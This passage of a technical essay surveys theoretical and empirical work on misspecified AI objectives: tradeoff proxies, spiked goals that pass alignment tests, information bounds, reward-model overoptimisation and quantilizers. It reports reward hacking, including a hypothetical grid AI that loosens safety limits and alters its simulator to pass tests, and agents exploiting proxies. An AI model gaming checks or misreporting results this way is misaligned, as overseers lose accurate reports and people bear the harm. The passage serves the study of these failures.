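In this model, leaving out something people value does harm because the AI takes resources away from it. If the AI had to leave the ignored features as they were, any gain in its score could also be a gain for people. Suppose three goods share 75 units, the value to people is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, and the present amounts are 49, 25 and 1. The present value is 7 + 5 + 1 = 13. An AI that counts only the first and third goods gives 37.5 units to each and none to the second, which lowers the value to 12.2. But if the AI has to leave the second good at 25, it divides the other 50 units evenly between the first and third. All three goods then have 25 units, for a value of 15, which is the highest possible.

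The choice of goods in this example follows a rule from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. At each step, the designers work out how much value one more unit of resource would add if spent on each feature. They tell the AI to count only the features where that unit would add the most and the least, and to hold everything else constant. The AI moves resources from the feature where they add the least to the one where they add the most, and the designers choose again. If the compactness condition holds and the utility function and resource limit have suitable shapes, this process leads to the best possible world. The AI's objective is never complete, so even a large, permanent goal gap needn't do harm if the designers keep changing what the AI leaves out.

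Neth doubts that designers could follow this rule. They would have to measure every feature at some point, as well as how much people care about it. They would also have to keep the AI from changing features they may be unable to measure. Designers who could do all this would hardly need a proxy.

Updating the objective without controlling how the AI pursues it isn't enough either. An AI might accept an enormous loss in a feature its objective leaves out for a tiny gain in one it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if designers have to guard against the worst such behaviour, the best they can do is switch the AI off immediately, which gains them nothing.

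### Valuing everything, in the wrong proportions

An AI could also care about every feature people care about but give some of them too little weight. Suppose again that 100 units are split between x and y, but the AI now gives y a lower weight, w, than people do. If the value to people is √x + √y, the AI maximises √x + w√y. In the logarithmic case, the y term is likewise multiplied by w.

| AI's weight on y | Value to people, square roots | Value to people, logarithms |
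|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| 0 (omitted) | 10.0 | Falls without limit |

Harm grows with the gap in both columns, and halving the weight on y does fairly little damage. Under the square roots, an AI that gives y a hundredth of its proper weight does almost as much harm as one that ignores it. Under the logarithms, an AI that gives y even that small weight keeps about one unit of it, which prevents an unlimited loss. An AI that gives even a little weight to consciousness might therefore be much safer than one that gives it none.

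In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross and colleagues examine the worst an AI could do if its goals leave out or misweigh something people value. They call an AI's objective a tradeoff proxy if it rises with every feature in people's utility function, whatever relative importance it gives them. A powerful AI with such an objective ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of worlds where no feature can rise without another falling, so it never wastes resources that could have produced more of something people want.

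People may still dislike parts of the frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the range of possible worlds is bounded, there is a tradeoff proxy that reduces value to a level η or below if and only if some world on the frontier is worth η or less to people. In the worst case, then, an AI that values everything people value will bring about the world on the frontier that they like least.

One half of the proof is simple. If a world has more of some feature than another and no less of any, every tradeoff proxy gives it a higher score, so the world the AI ranks highest must be on the frontier. The harder half is to find, for any world on the frontier, an objective that ranks it above all others. Roughly, we could score each world by its largest shortfall from the chosen one in any feature. The chosen world is on the frontier, so every other possible world falls short of it in some feature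 and ranks below it. Improvements in the other features don't change this score, so Cross and colleagues construct a more complicated one that counts them.

Their example is an AI that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its training has taught it to value both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can serve a few excellent meals or many poor ones. Every efficient combination is optimal under some objective that gives weight to both, including the one where the AI serves as many meals as possible and no customer is satisfied. The owners presumably wanted a compromise, but training the AI to care about both goals doesn't guarantee one.

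The theorem covers any degree of misweighting. An AI that would give up any amount of satisfaction for a few extra meals meets the definition, and so does one that slightly overvalues quantity. If we measured the goal gap by counting the features an AI ignores, both would have a gap of zero, as would an AI that shared the owners' goals exactly. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against treating a complete list of human values as a guarantee of safety, but it isn't evidence that slight errors in the weights are disastrous. It also doesn't establish how likely training is to produce any of these objectives.

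How much people lose from a given error in the weights depends on the shape of the frontier. Cross and colleagues mention a case where people value 2a + b and the AI values a + 2b. Suppose a and b can add up to at most 10, so the frontier is a straight line. People would choose 10 of a, which is worth 20 to them, but the AI chooses 10 of b, which is worth only half as much to them. Now suppose the squares of a and b can add up to at most 100, so the frontier is a quarter-circle. The best world is worth 22.4 to people, and the AI chooses one worth 17.9, a loss of only a fifth. The loss is smaller because each further unit of b now requires giving up more and more of a, so the AI chooses a mix of the two instead of only b.

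If a and b didn't compete, so the world could have 10 of each at once, the frontier would be a single point. Both people and the AI would choose that point, so the wrong weights would do no harm. At the other extreme, Cross and colleagues describe a diamond-shaped range of possible worlds with the best world for people at one corner and the worst at another. Both corners are on the frontier, so an AI that values both features can still bring about the worst world. Cross and colleagues regard both extremes as unnatural.

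Cross (2026), in *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, suggests that each feature could also be one person's utility function. An AI that cared about everyone, but cared about Fred a million times as much as anyone else, would then be a tradeoff proxy for an objective that treats everyone equally. It would never make other people worse off without benefiting Fred or someone else, but it might take nearly everything they had to improve Fred's life slightly.

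The restaurant AI in this example values everything in the owners' utility function only because the example leaves out other things they care about. Cross notes that a real AI trained only on meals and satisfaction might fund the robbery of a wealthier restaurant.

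## Goals that match ours in almost every situation

In the example with ten outcomes, goal A matched the human scores except that it gave the worst outcome the highest score. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross and colleagues ask when a goal like that could pass a test of how well an AI's scores match people's. In their model, researchers train an AI until its goal passes the test, then let it optimise the world without any further correction to the goal.

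They define an optimiser as a rule that takes the AI's goal, a starting probability for each state of the world and a number k for optimisation power, and returns new probabilities. It has to meet three conditions:

1. When k is zero, the probabilities stay as they were.
2. As k rises, the average score by the AI's own goal never falls.
3. As k grows without limit, the world almost certainly ends up in a state that the AI scores close to its maximum.

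A fourth condition, that the average score approaches the maximum, is equivalent to the third when scores have upper and lower limits, as they do here. One such optimiser is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × score) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Another jumps straight to a single top-scoring state.

A goal is η-catastrophic if unlimited optimisation lowers the average value to people to η or below, regardless of which optimiser the AI uses or what the starting probabilities are. If η is the value of the worst possible state, the goal is simply called catastrophic.

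This definition is strict enough to exclude a goal that ranks the best and worst states as tied for first, because some optimiser would choose the best one. But the worst possible state means the worst one in the model, which need not be terrible. If the worst state in the model were a late train, an AI that wanted the train to be late would have a catastrophic goal by this definition.

### One wrong score

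The simplest version of the model has a finite number of states, N, which people and the AI score on the common scale from 0 to 1. The AI passes the test if its scores differ from the human scores on at most a share β of the states. Theorem 4.1 covers cases where people don't value every state equally and don't give any state the top score of 1. In these cases, a catastrophic goal can pass the test if and only if β is at least 1/N.

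The proof has two cases. If β is below 1/N, the test allows no errors, so only the human goal passes. If β is 1/N or more, we can copy the human goal and change the score of the worst state to 1. Every other score is below 1, so the AI's goal now ranks the worst state highest, and any optimiser with enough power will bring it about.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

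| Switches | What happens | Human value | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ab | Only train 2 turns, which slows it down | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ba | Only train 1 turns, which slows it down | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| bb | Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four states, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4. If the states start out equally likely and the AI is a Boltzmann optimiser, the chance of a crash rises from 25% at k = 0 to about 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50. At the same values of k, the average value to people falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to less than 0.01.

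A test that allows errors on a quarter of all states is lenient, but the same problem arises with much stricter tests when there are more states. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so one wrong score gives an error rate of less than one in a million. Someone who checked 10,000 settings at random would have about a 1% chance of finding the error.

The result is less bleak if people consider some states perfect. Theorem 4.2 shows that if people rate M of the N states at 1 and use at least three different scores overall, a catastrophic goal can pass only if β is at least (M + 1)/N. The AI can't score any state above 1, so if it gave even one perfect state a 1, that state would at least tie for first place and some optimiser would choose it. A catastrophic goal therefore has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate a bad one. If 100,000 out of a million states are perfect,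 the AI has to misjudge at least 100,001 states, so its goal would fail a test with β = 0.1.

However, this depends on people giving those 100,000 states the maximum score of 1. If they rated them at 0.999 instead, Theorem 4.1 would apply and one error would be enough again. It seems odd for safety to depend on so small a difference.

### A spike in a continuous world

In the second version of the model, a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Under both goals, scores vary continuously across states, from 0 at the worst state to 1 at the best. Small errors no longer count in the test. The chance that the two scores differ by more than α at a randomly drawn state must be below β.

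Theorem 5.1 holds for every human goal of this kind and for all α and β between 0 and 1, however small: some catastrophic goal passes the test. It doesn't matter how the testers choose their samples, provided that they spread them out and don't give any single exact state a positive probability. Cross and colleagues construct the goal in four steps:

1. Raise any human score below λ to λ and lower any score above 1 − λ to 1 − λ, where λ is no more than half of α. Every change is within the tolerance.
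2. Add a narrow spike at the worst state, so that its score is 1.
3. Add a narrow downward spike at another state, so that its score is 0 and the scores still cover the whole range.
4. Make both spikes so narrow that the chance of sampling a state inside either of them is below β.

We can do this on the line from 0 to 1, where a state at x has a value of 1 − x². Let α be 0.02 and β be 0.001, with uniform sampling. The first step keeps the AI's scores between 0.01 and 0.99. The upward spike covers the last 0.0003 of the line, and the downward spike covers 0.0003 on each side of x = 0.5. The AI's scores are within 0.01 of the human ones on more than 99.9% of the line, yet its favourite state is x = 1, which has a value of 0. If we measure the goal gap by d, the position of the AI's favourite state, it is 1, the largest possible.

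Checking the worst state wouldn't help much. If there is only one worst state and the testers always include it, no fully catastrophic goal can pass. But a goal can have its spike at a neighbouring state that is almost as bad, so for any η above zero, some η-catastrophic goal still passes.

### Would training produce such a goal?

These theorems prove that some goals that pass the test are catastrophic, but not that an AI is likely to learn one. Cross and colleagues call their construction "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Theorem 5.1 allows any continuous function as a goal, including functions with spikes too narrow for any real AI to represent. Both versions of the model also assume unlimited optimisation power, so the theorems don't establish how much an AI would need to find such a spike.

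To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, we need a prior, which specifies how likely training is to produce each goal. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so a simplicity prior is a natural choice. It measures a goal's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and each extra bit roughly halves the goal's probability.

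The length of that program depends on the programming language or, more formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A follow-up post, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, argues that this choice can make a catastrophe as likely or unlikely as we want. For example, we could modify any such machine to output a particular catastrophic goal unless the program starts with ten zeros, in which case it runs the rest of the program as usual. Only one random program in 1,024 starts with ten zeros, so the catastrophic goal gets more than 99.9% of the probability. If we built in the human goal instead, the chance of a catastrophe would be below 0.1%.

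Nobody would propose either machine as a model of training, but the choice of language also matters among more ordinary languages. Suppose we write a program for the human goal on the railway with 20 switches. Adding one exception takes about 20 bits to name a setting and c bits to say that this setting scores 1. Each goal with one exception is less than a millionth as likely as the human goal, but there are about a million of them, so together they are about 1/2^c times as likely. That is an eighth as likely if c is 3, and a billionth as likely if c is 30. Most of the exceptions would fall on settings other than the worst, but the risk still depends heavily on c, which differs between languages.

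A simplicity prior doesn't necessarily favour the human goal either. If human values take as much information to specify as Yudkowsky thinks, many cruder goals will have shorter programs, and some of them may pass the test.

A standard defence of simplicity priors is that different ones converge as more data comes in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this is in tension with how supporters defend the ideal prior against the objection that no computer can calculate it. They turn to computable approximations, but these don't always converge. Even with the ideal prior, more data helps only if it distinguishes between the goals. The human goal and a copy with a spike predict the same judgements until someone asks about a state inside the spike.

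A reader of the follow-up post questions whether a simplicity prior is suitable. An AI learns from an enormous amount of data, so its goal could end up about as complex as the data. To find out how common spiked goals are, researchers would have to study what real training produces.

### Checking every score

A limit of ε on the largest disagreement would rule out the spike and guarantee that people lose at most 2ε. In the example on the line, the AI's score at x = 1 is wrong by one point, so its goal would break any limit below 1. As with goal A, it is hard to know that the limit holds in every state.

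A result about neural networks suggests how hard it is to establish from samples that an AI's goals closely match ours in every situation. For functions known only to be well approximated by neural networks, *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) derives a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs to guarantee an error of at most ε everywhere. The bound grows like (1/ε)^d, where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 with 15 inputs would take at least 10³⁰ samples, and a description of the world would need far more than 15 inputs.

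*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about functions that a small network can represent exactly. In one case with 15 inputs and seven layers, keeping the error low everywhere would take more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. A low average error is far easier to achieve.

These are worst-case results, because the method has to work for every function in a broad class. Human values might belong to an easier class, and for some classes the number of samples needed doesn't greatly exceed the number of parameters that define the function. Developers can also examine the AI's network instead of only sampling its outputs. But they would still have to compare the network with the human objective, which they can learn about only by asking people or observing their behavior.

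### How many bits does a safe objective need?

Marklund and colleagues measure how closely an AI's objective matches people's by how much information it carries about human preferences, rather than by counting wrong scores. Their measure, mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing the AI's objective reduces our uncertainty about the human one. An objective chosen without regard to human preferences carries zero bits about them.

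Suppose designers describe their preferences in a message of fixed length, and those preferences affect the AI's objective only through this message. The message must then have at least as many bits as the objective contains about their preferences. If the length can vary, the average length can be slightly lower, but only by about 23 bits for an objective that contains 2.3 million bits about their preferences.

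One of their examples shows why designers might need to convey so much. An AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its software still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

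Theorem 1 turns this into a minimum number of bits. If the AI's expected performance is at least the safety threshold t, then:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [ t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)) ]

The baseline, b, is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The primordial value is the result of competently optimising an unrelated goal. Attainability, p, is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome with the highest chance.

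The part in square brackets measures the information needed to find a safe outcome more often than chance would. The factor 1/p is there because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so they need a contingency plan. If the AI can't bring about the first safe outcome on the list, it needs a second, and so on until it reaches one it can.

Marklund and colleagues first prove a simple case. Suppose, for example, that safe outcomes are worth 1, unsafe ones are worth 0, and 1% of outcomes are safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million batches. Only one batch will be possible, and the designers must write the AI's objective before they know which one. The AI will then bring about the outcome in that batch that scores highest on its objective.

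If the objective carries no information, that outcome is safe 1% of the time. To raise this to 50%, the objective has to carry an average of at least 2.33 bits about each batch:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33

Knowing about one batch doesn't help with any other, so the bits add up. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the total is about 2.3 million bits.

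The 2.3 million bits needed are only about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. If designers asked people to choose between two random outcomes at a time, each answer would provide at most one bit, so they would need at least 2.3 million answers. This would be expensive but possible. Lowering the baseline to 0.0001 raises the total only to 5.6 million bits, whereas lowering attainability to one in a trillion raises it to 2.3 trillion bits.

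Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitively large. For an AI that writes software, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of records. But the part of the formula in brackets depends on how hard it is to identify any safe outcome, not on the length of a complete record. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying one takes less than seven bits, and it would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

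The formula also gives the best performance possible with a given amount of information. With the same baseline of 0.01 and attainability of one in a million, the limits are as follows.

| Information about human preferences | Highest possible expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.01 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.07 |
| 1 million bits | 0.28 |
| 2.3 million bits | 0.50 |
| 6.6 million bits | 1.00 |

The less an objective reflects human preferences, the lower the upper limit on the value people can expect. This looks like premise 3, but an AI can do much worse than the limit. The exact reverse of the human objective carries just as much information as the human objective, since we can work out either one from the other. A goal with a single spike on the worst outcome also carries nearly all the information. In this model, an objective needs a certain amount of information to be safe, but that amount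 doesn't guarantee safety.

### When one outcome tells us about another

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people hate a blackout at noon would give the AI no information about a blackout at 12:01. Real preferences aren't independent, and an AI that understood why people dislike blackouts could apply this to millions of outcomes it had never seen. It might therefore need far fewer bits.

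Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give a partial answer in Theorem 2. They sort the outcomes into cells, where outcomes in the same cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. The AI knows the cells, so it can generalise perfectly within each one but not at all between them. The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the chance that the AI can bring about at least one of the outcomes in a cell.

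Generalisation therefore reduces the number of bits only if cells are easier to reach than single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that cells may not be easier to reach, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, each action has one certain result, and the outcomes in a cell are either all possible or all impossible. A cell is then exactly as hard to reach as any outcome in it, so the total would still be 2.3 million bits.

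This seems doubtful, because outcomes that people value equally can differ in details the AI doesn't control. If a customer is going to report a fault at 9:01, the AI can't bring about a future in which she reports it at 9:02, though people would hardly care which happened. If a cell contains a million such outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the chance that at least one is possible is about 63%. If no cell is easier to reach than this one, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to less than four. Four bits might still be far too few for safety, but the theorem would no longer rule them out.

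The truth is probably between these two cases. Where it falls depends on how much of the variation between similar outcomes is outside the AI's control, which the theorem doesn't determine. Assuming that nothing carries over from one cell to another is also unrealistic, since someone who objects to losing electricity will probably object to losing water too. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

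Both theorems also assume that how good an outcome is is independent of whether it is possible. But designers often know of an outcome that is acceptable and easy to bring about, such as the grid running much as it does today. An objective that favoured this outcome might not need a long contingency plan. However, it would give up most of the benefits of a powerful AI, and the designers would still have to specify what counts as running much as it does today.

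The designers need information about all million batches only because they fix the objective before anyone knows what will be possible. If they could wait until they knew the batch, they would need to convey only the 2.33 bits for it. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the AI keep learning what people want while it works, by asking them about outcomes it is unsure of. This would reduce how much designers have to specify in advance, but only as long as the AI keeps asking and acting on the answers.

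## How more capability changes the harm of a fixed gap

The theorems about goals with a single spike assume unlimited optimisation power, which no real AI has. As an AI with a fixed goal becomes more capable, it often does people more good at first and then more harm, as happened with goal A in the ten-outcome example.

True value rises at first because the easiest ways to raise a proxy score are usually real improvements. When a language model starts giving clear, relevant answers, people like them, and a reward model trained on people's judgements gives them higher scores. When the language model runs out of such improvements, the main way left to raise its score is to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, if the reward model scores long answers slightly too high, the language model can keep raising its score by adding unwanted paragraphs.

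### Measuring the rise and fall

To study this in language models, researchers often measure how far optimisation has gone using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the optimised model gives. If a model used to give an answer 1% of the time and now always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

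Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in GPT-3 models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

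They tried two methods. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes through training. The gold score followed a different curve for each:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the change in the gold score since the start, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

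In best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The gain would return to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

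Larger reward models led to better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, so the improvement came from a smaller β, which makes the gold score peak higher and after more optimisation. If a larger reward model has a smaller goal gap, a smaller gap did less harm once optimisation had gone far, as expected from premise 3.

The size of the language model made less difference to overoptimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. In this experiment, the harm depended on how hard the model optimised the proxy, and starting with a better language model didn't increase it.

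The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested such methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score, and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one and test it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they used best-of-n to choose from up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score reached. The gain at this peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the peak gain would therefore require raising M to about its fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons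 to a trillion. In their theory, the KL divergence that the data can support grows only as log M.

The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. A formula using log M without the square root did nearly as well, and slightly better in some of the noisy tests, so the experiment is good evidence that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns, but it is not good evidence of the exact rate. The experiment also used a reward model in place of people, and it selected among existing answers instead of training a new language model.

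The theory of Aouad and colleagues also implies that true value doesn't have to fall as an AI optimises a proxy further. In their proof, the proxy scores each answer at its expected true value, given the comparisons so far. An answer that appears in no comparison gets only an average score, so the AI has no reason to seek it out. Optimising such a proxy further can't lower the expected true value, which levels off once the AI has used all the information in the data. But this result requires correct assumptions about how likely good and bad answers are, and ordinary reward models aren't guaranteed to meet that condition.

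### Sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that true reward can also fall abruptly as agents become more capable, which gives developers less warning than a smooth decline would. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by making their neural networks larger. As capability increased, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it dropped suddenly when the agent switched to a different strategy.

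In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and the proxy again rewarded average speed instead of short journeys. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten cars are on the highway and an eleventh is waiting to merge. If it merges, all eleven travel at 27 metres a second. If it stops, the other ten travel at 30 and the average speed of all eleven is 27.3, so stopping scores slightly higher even though the people in the stopped car never arrive. Merging very slowly might hold up the other cars so much that it scores worse than either merging normally or stopping. In that case, developers would see no intermediate behaviour to warn them of the switch from merging to stopping.

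Gao and colleagues may have seen smooth curves partly because they averaged over many prompts. A language model could abruptly change its strategy on one prompt without visibly affecting the average, whereas the traffic agent's whole score depended on a single decision.

The kind of error also seemed to matter. Four of the proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* included everything in the true reward but gave part of it too little weight, and true reward fell as networks grew with only one of these. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only some of the roads, and true reward fell with four of them. Nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish a rule. One that seemed harmless gave too little weight to smooth flying in Riverraid, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, true reward rose and then fell.

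More capability sometimes raised the true reward. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. Whether a stronger agent does more harm thus depends on whether its extra ability lets it use a strategy that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true objective.

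### How large the errors can get

Noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score equal to the true value plus an independent error, with both following a bell curve. The expected true gain is then a fixed share of the proxy gain:

true gain = proxy gain × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the true value and the proxy's error vary equally, true value rises half as much as the proxy score. True value never falls, however hard the AI optimises.

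As with the 2ε bound, limiting the size of the errors limits the harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a proxy as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is an answer's true acceptability, s is an irrelevant feature that people happened to reward, and α measures alignment. With α = 0.8, an answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.72, and an answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1 scores 0.76, so the AI picks the worse one. But if s always lies between 0 and 1, the AI can never lose more than (1 − α)/α in q, which is 0.25 when α = 0.8.

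*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that have no such limit. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so that enormous errors are not especially rare.

Suppose half of all possible answers are worth 10 to people and the rest are worth 0. The proxy scores each answer at its value plus an independent error of at least 1, and the AI picks at random from the answers that score above some minimum. The chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(1 − x) in the light-tailed case.

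| Minimum score | Share of answers that qualify, heavy tail | Average value, heavy tail | Average value, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 1 in 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,800 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1 in 840,000 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 5.1 | 10.0 |

To score 1,000, a good answer needs an error of 990 and a worthless one needs an error of 1,000. With a heavy tail, the two errors are almost equally likely, so a high score is almost no evidence of an answer's value. With a light tail, the smaller error is about 22,000 times as likely, and nearly all the qualifying answers are good. The goal is the same in every row, and only the AI's selectiveness changes.

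Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when errors have a heavy tail. In the example, the original model makes an error above a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. If training raises this to once in 100,000, the average error rises by 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The proxy score improves hugely, although 99.999% of the answers are no better than before. With the light tail, the same rise in average error requires a divergence of at least 12 nats.

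In this work, "catastrophic" means only that optimisation leaves people no better off than the original model did, as when the average value in the table returns to 5. The theorem doesn't imply a worse outcome, though one could occur if high-scoring errors were also harmful.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random and generated texts and searched for texts that scored unusually high. Most of the results looked light-tailed. The best text they found for one reward model was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every text, so more extreme scores may exist.

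If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, true value shouldn't fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on value, because the same feature that earns an answer an undeserved high score may also make it worse. Suppose a proxy scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but mediocre ones noisily. It may be right on average at every level of quality, but if excellent answers are rare enough, most of the highest scores will go to mediocre answers that were scored too high by chance.

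Limiting the reward to a fixed range would rule out enormous errors, but it could also create a new gap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades stocks. If its reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, it has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Using a poor proxy gently

If true value rises before it falls, developers could try to stop near the peak. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can make even a very poor proxy useful. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, starts with the policies that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. At first, the AI chooses among these at random. It then shifts towards the ones with more proxy reward by maximising:

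λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the random choice

λ represents optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ above zero that together give a result better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

The proof uses a proxy equal to η × true reward plus random noise. When η is tiny, the proxy contains almost no information about the true reward. Under slight pressure, the AI moves probability towards each policy roughly in proportion to its proxy reward. The noise favours bad policies as often as good ones, so its effects cancel on average, while the small true component always favours better policies. Value therefore starts to rise at a rate of η times the average variance in the policies' true performance.

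The rise can be very small. For example, if there are two policies, worth 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25, and with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 the expected value goes from 0.5 to about 0.5025. The theorem also doesn't cover every poor proxy, since a proxy that reversed the true reward would make things worse from the start. It proves only the rise. The fall comes from Theorem 1, which shows that a fully capable AI with too little information about human preferences performs below the safety threshold.

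To find the best λ, designers would have to keep checking the true value, as Gao and colleagues could with their gold model. If the true value drops as suddenly as it did in the traffic simulation, designers might not find the limit until they have passed it.

Another way to limit optimisation is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It replaces the search for the single best action with three steps:

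1. Start with a range of ordinary actions and how often, say, a careful person would take each one.
2. Rank the actions by the AI's own score and keep the top share, q.
3. Choose at random from that share, keeping the actions' original proportions.

Choosing at random from the top fraction q of actions can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was. If a careful person would cause a disaster one time in a million, an AI that chooses this way from the top 1% of that person's possible actions causes one at most one time in 10,000, however badly it misjudges disasters. Similarly, best-of-n, which picks from n answers, can make any particular answer at most n times as likely.

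This protection reduces performance. Suppose the benefits of ordinary actions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one action in a million is disastrous, with a harm of 1,000 on the same scale. In the worst case, the AI ranks every disastrous action at the top but judges the benefits of all other actions correctly.

| Share the AI chooses from | Average benefit | Worst expected loss from disasters | Net |
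|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

Each step makes the AI ten times as selective. The benefit rises by less each time, while the possible loss grows tenfold, so the best cutoff is near the top 1%. If disasters were a thousand times as harmful, even the top 10% would be too selective.

A quantilizer is also unlikely to do anything that people would almost never do themselves. If a careful researcher had a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a cure for some disease, choosing from the top 1% of the researcher's actions would raise that chance to at most one in ten billion. Marklund and colleagues think the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things humans don't know how to do, and they acknowledge that limiting its capability also limits this value.

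The protection also weakens over many decisions. An AI that chooses from the top half of its options 20 times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely. To keep the original guarantee, the designers would have to apply the limit to whole plans, which would require knowing how often careful people follow each plan.

### The Hugging Face break-in

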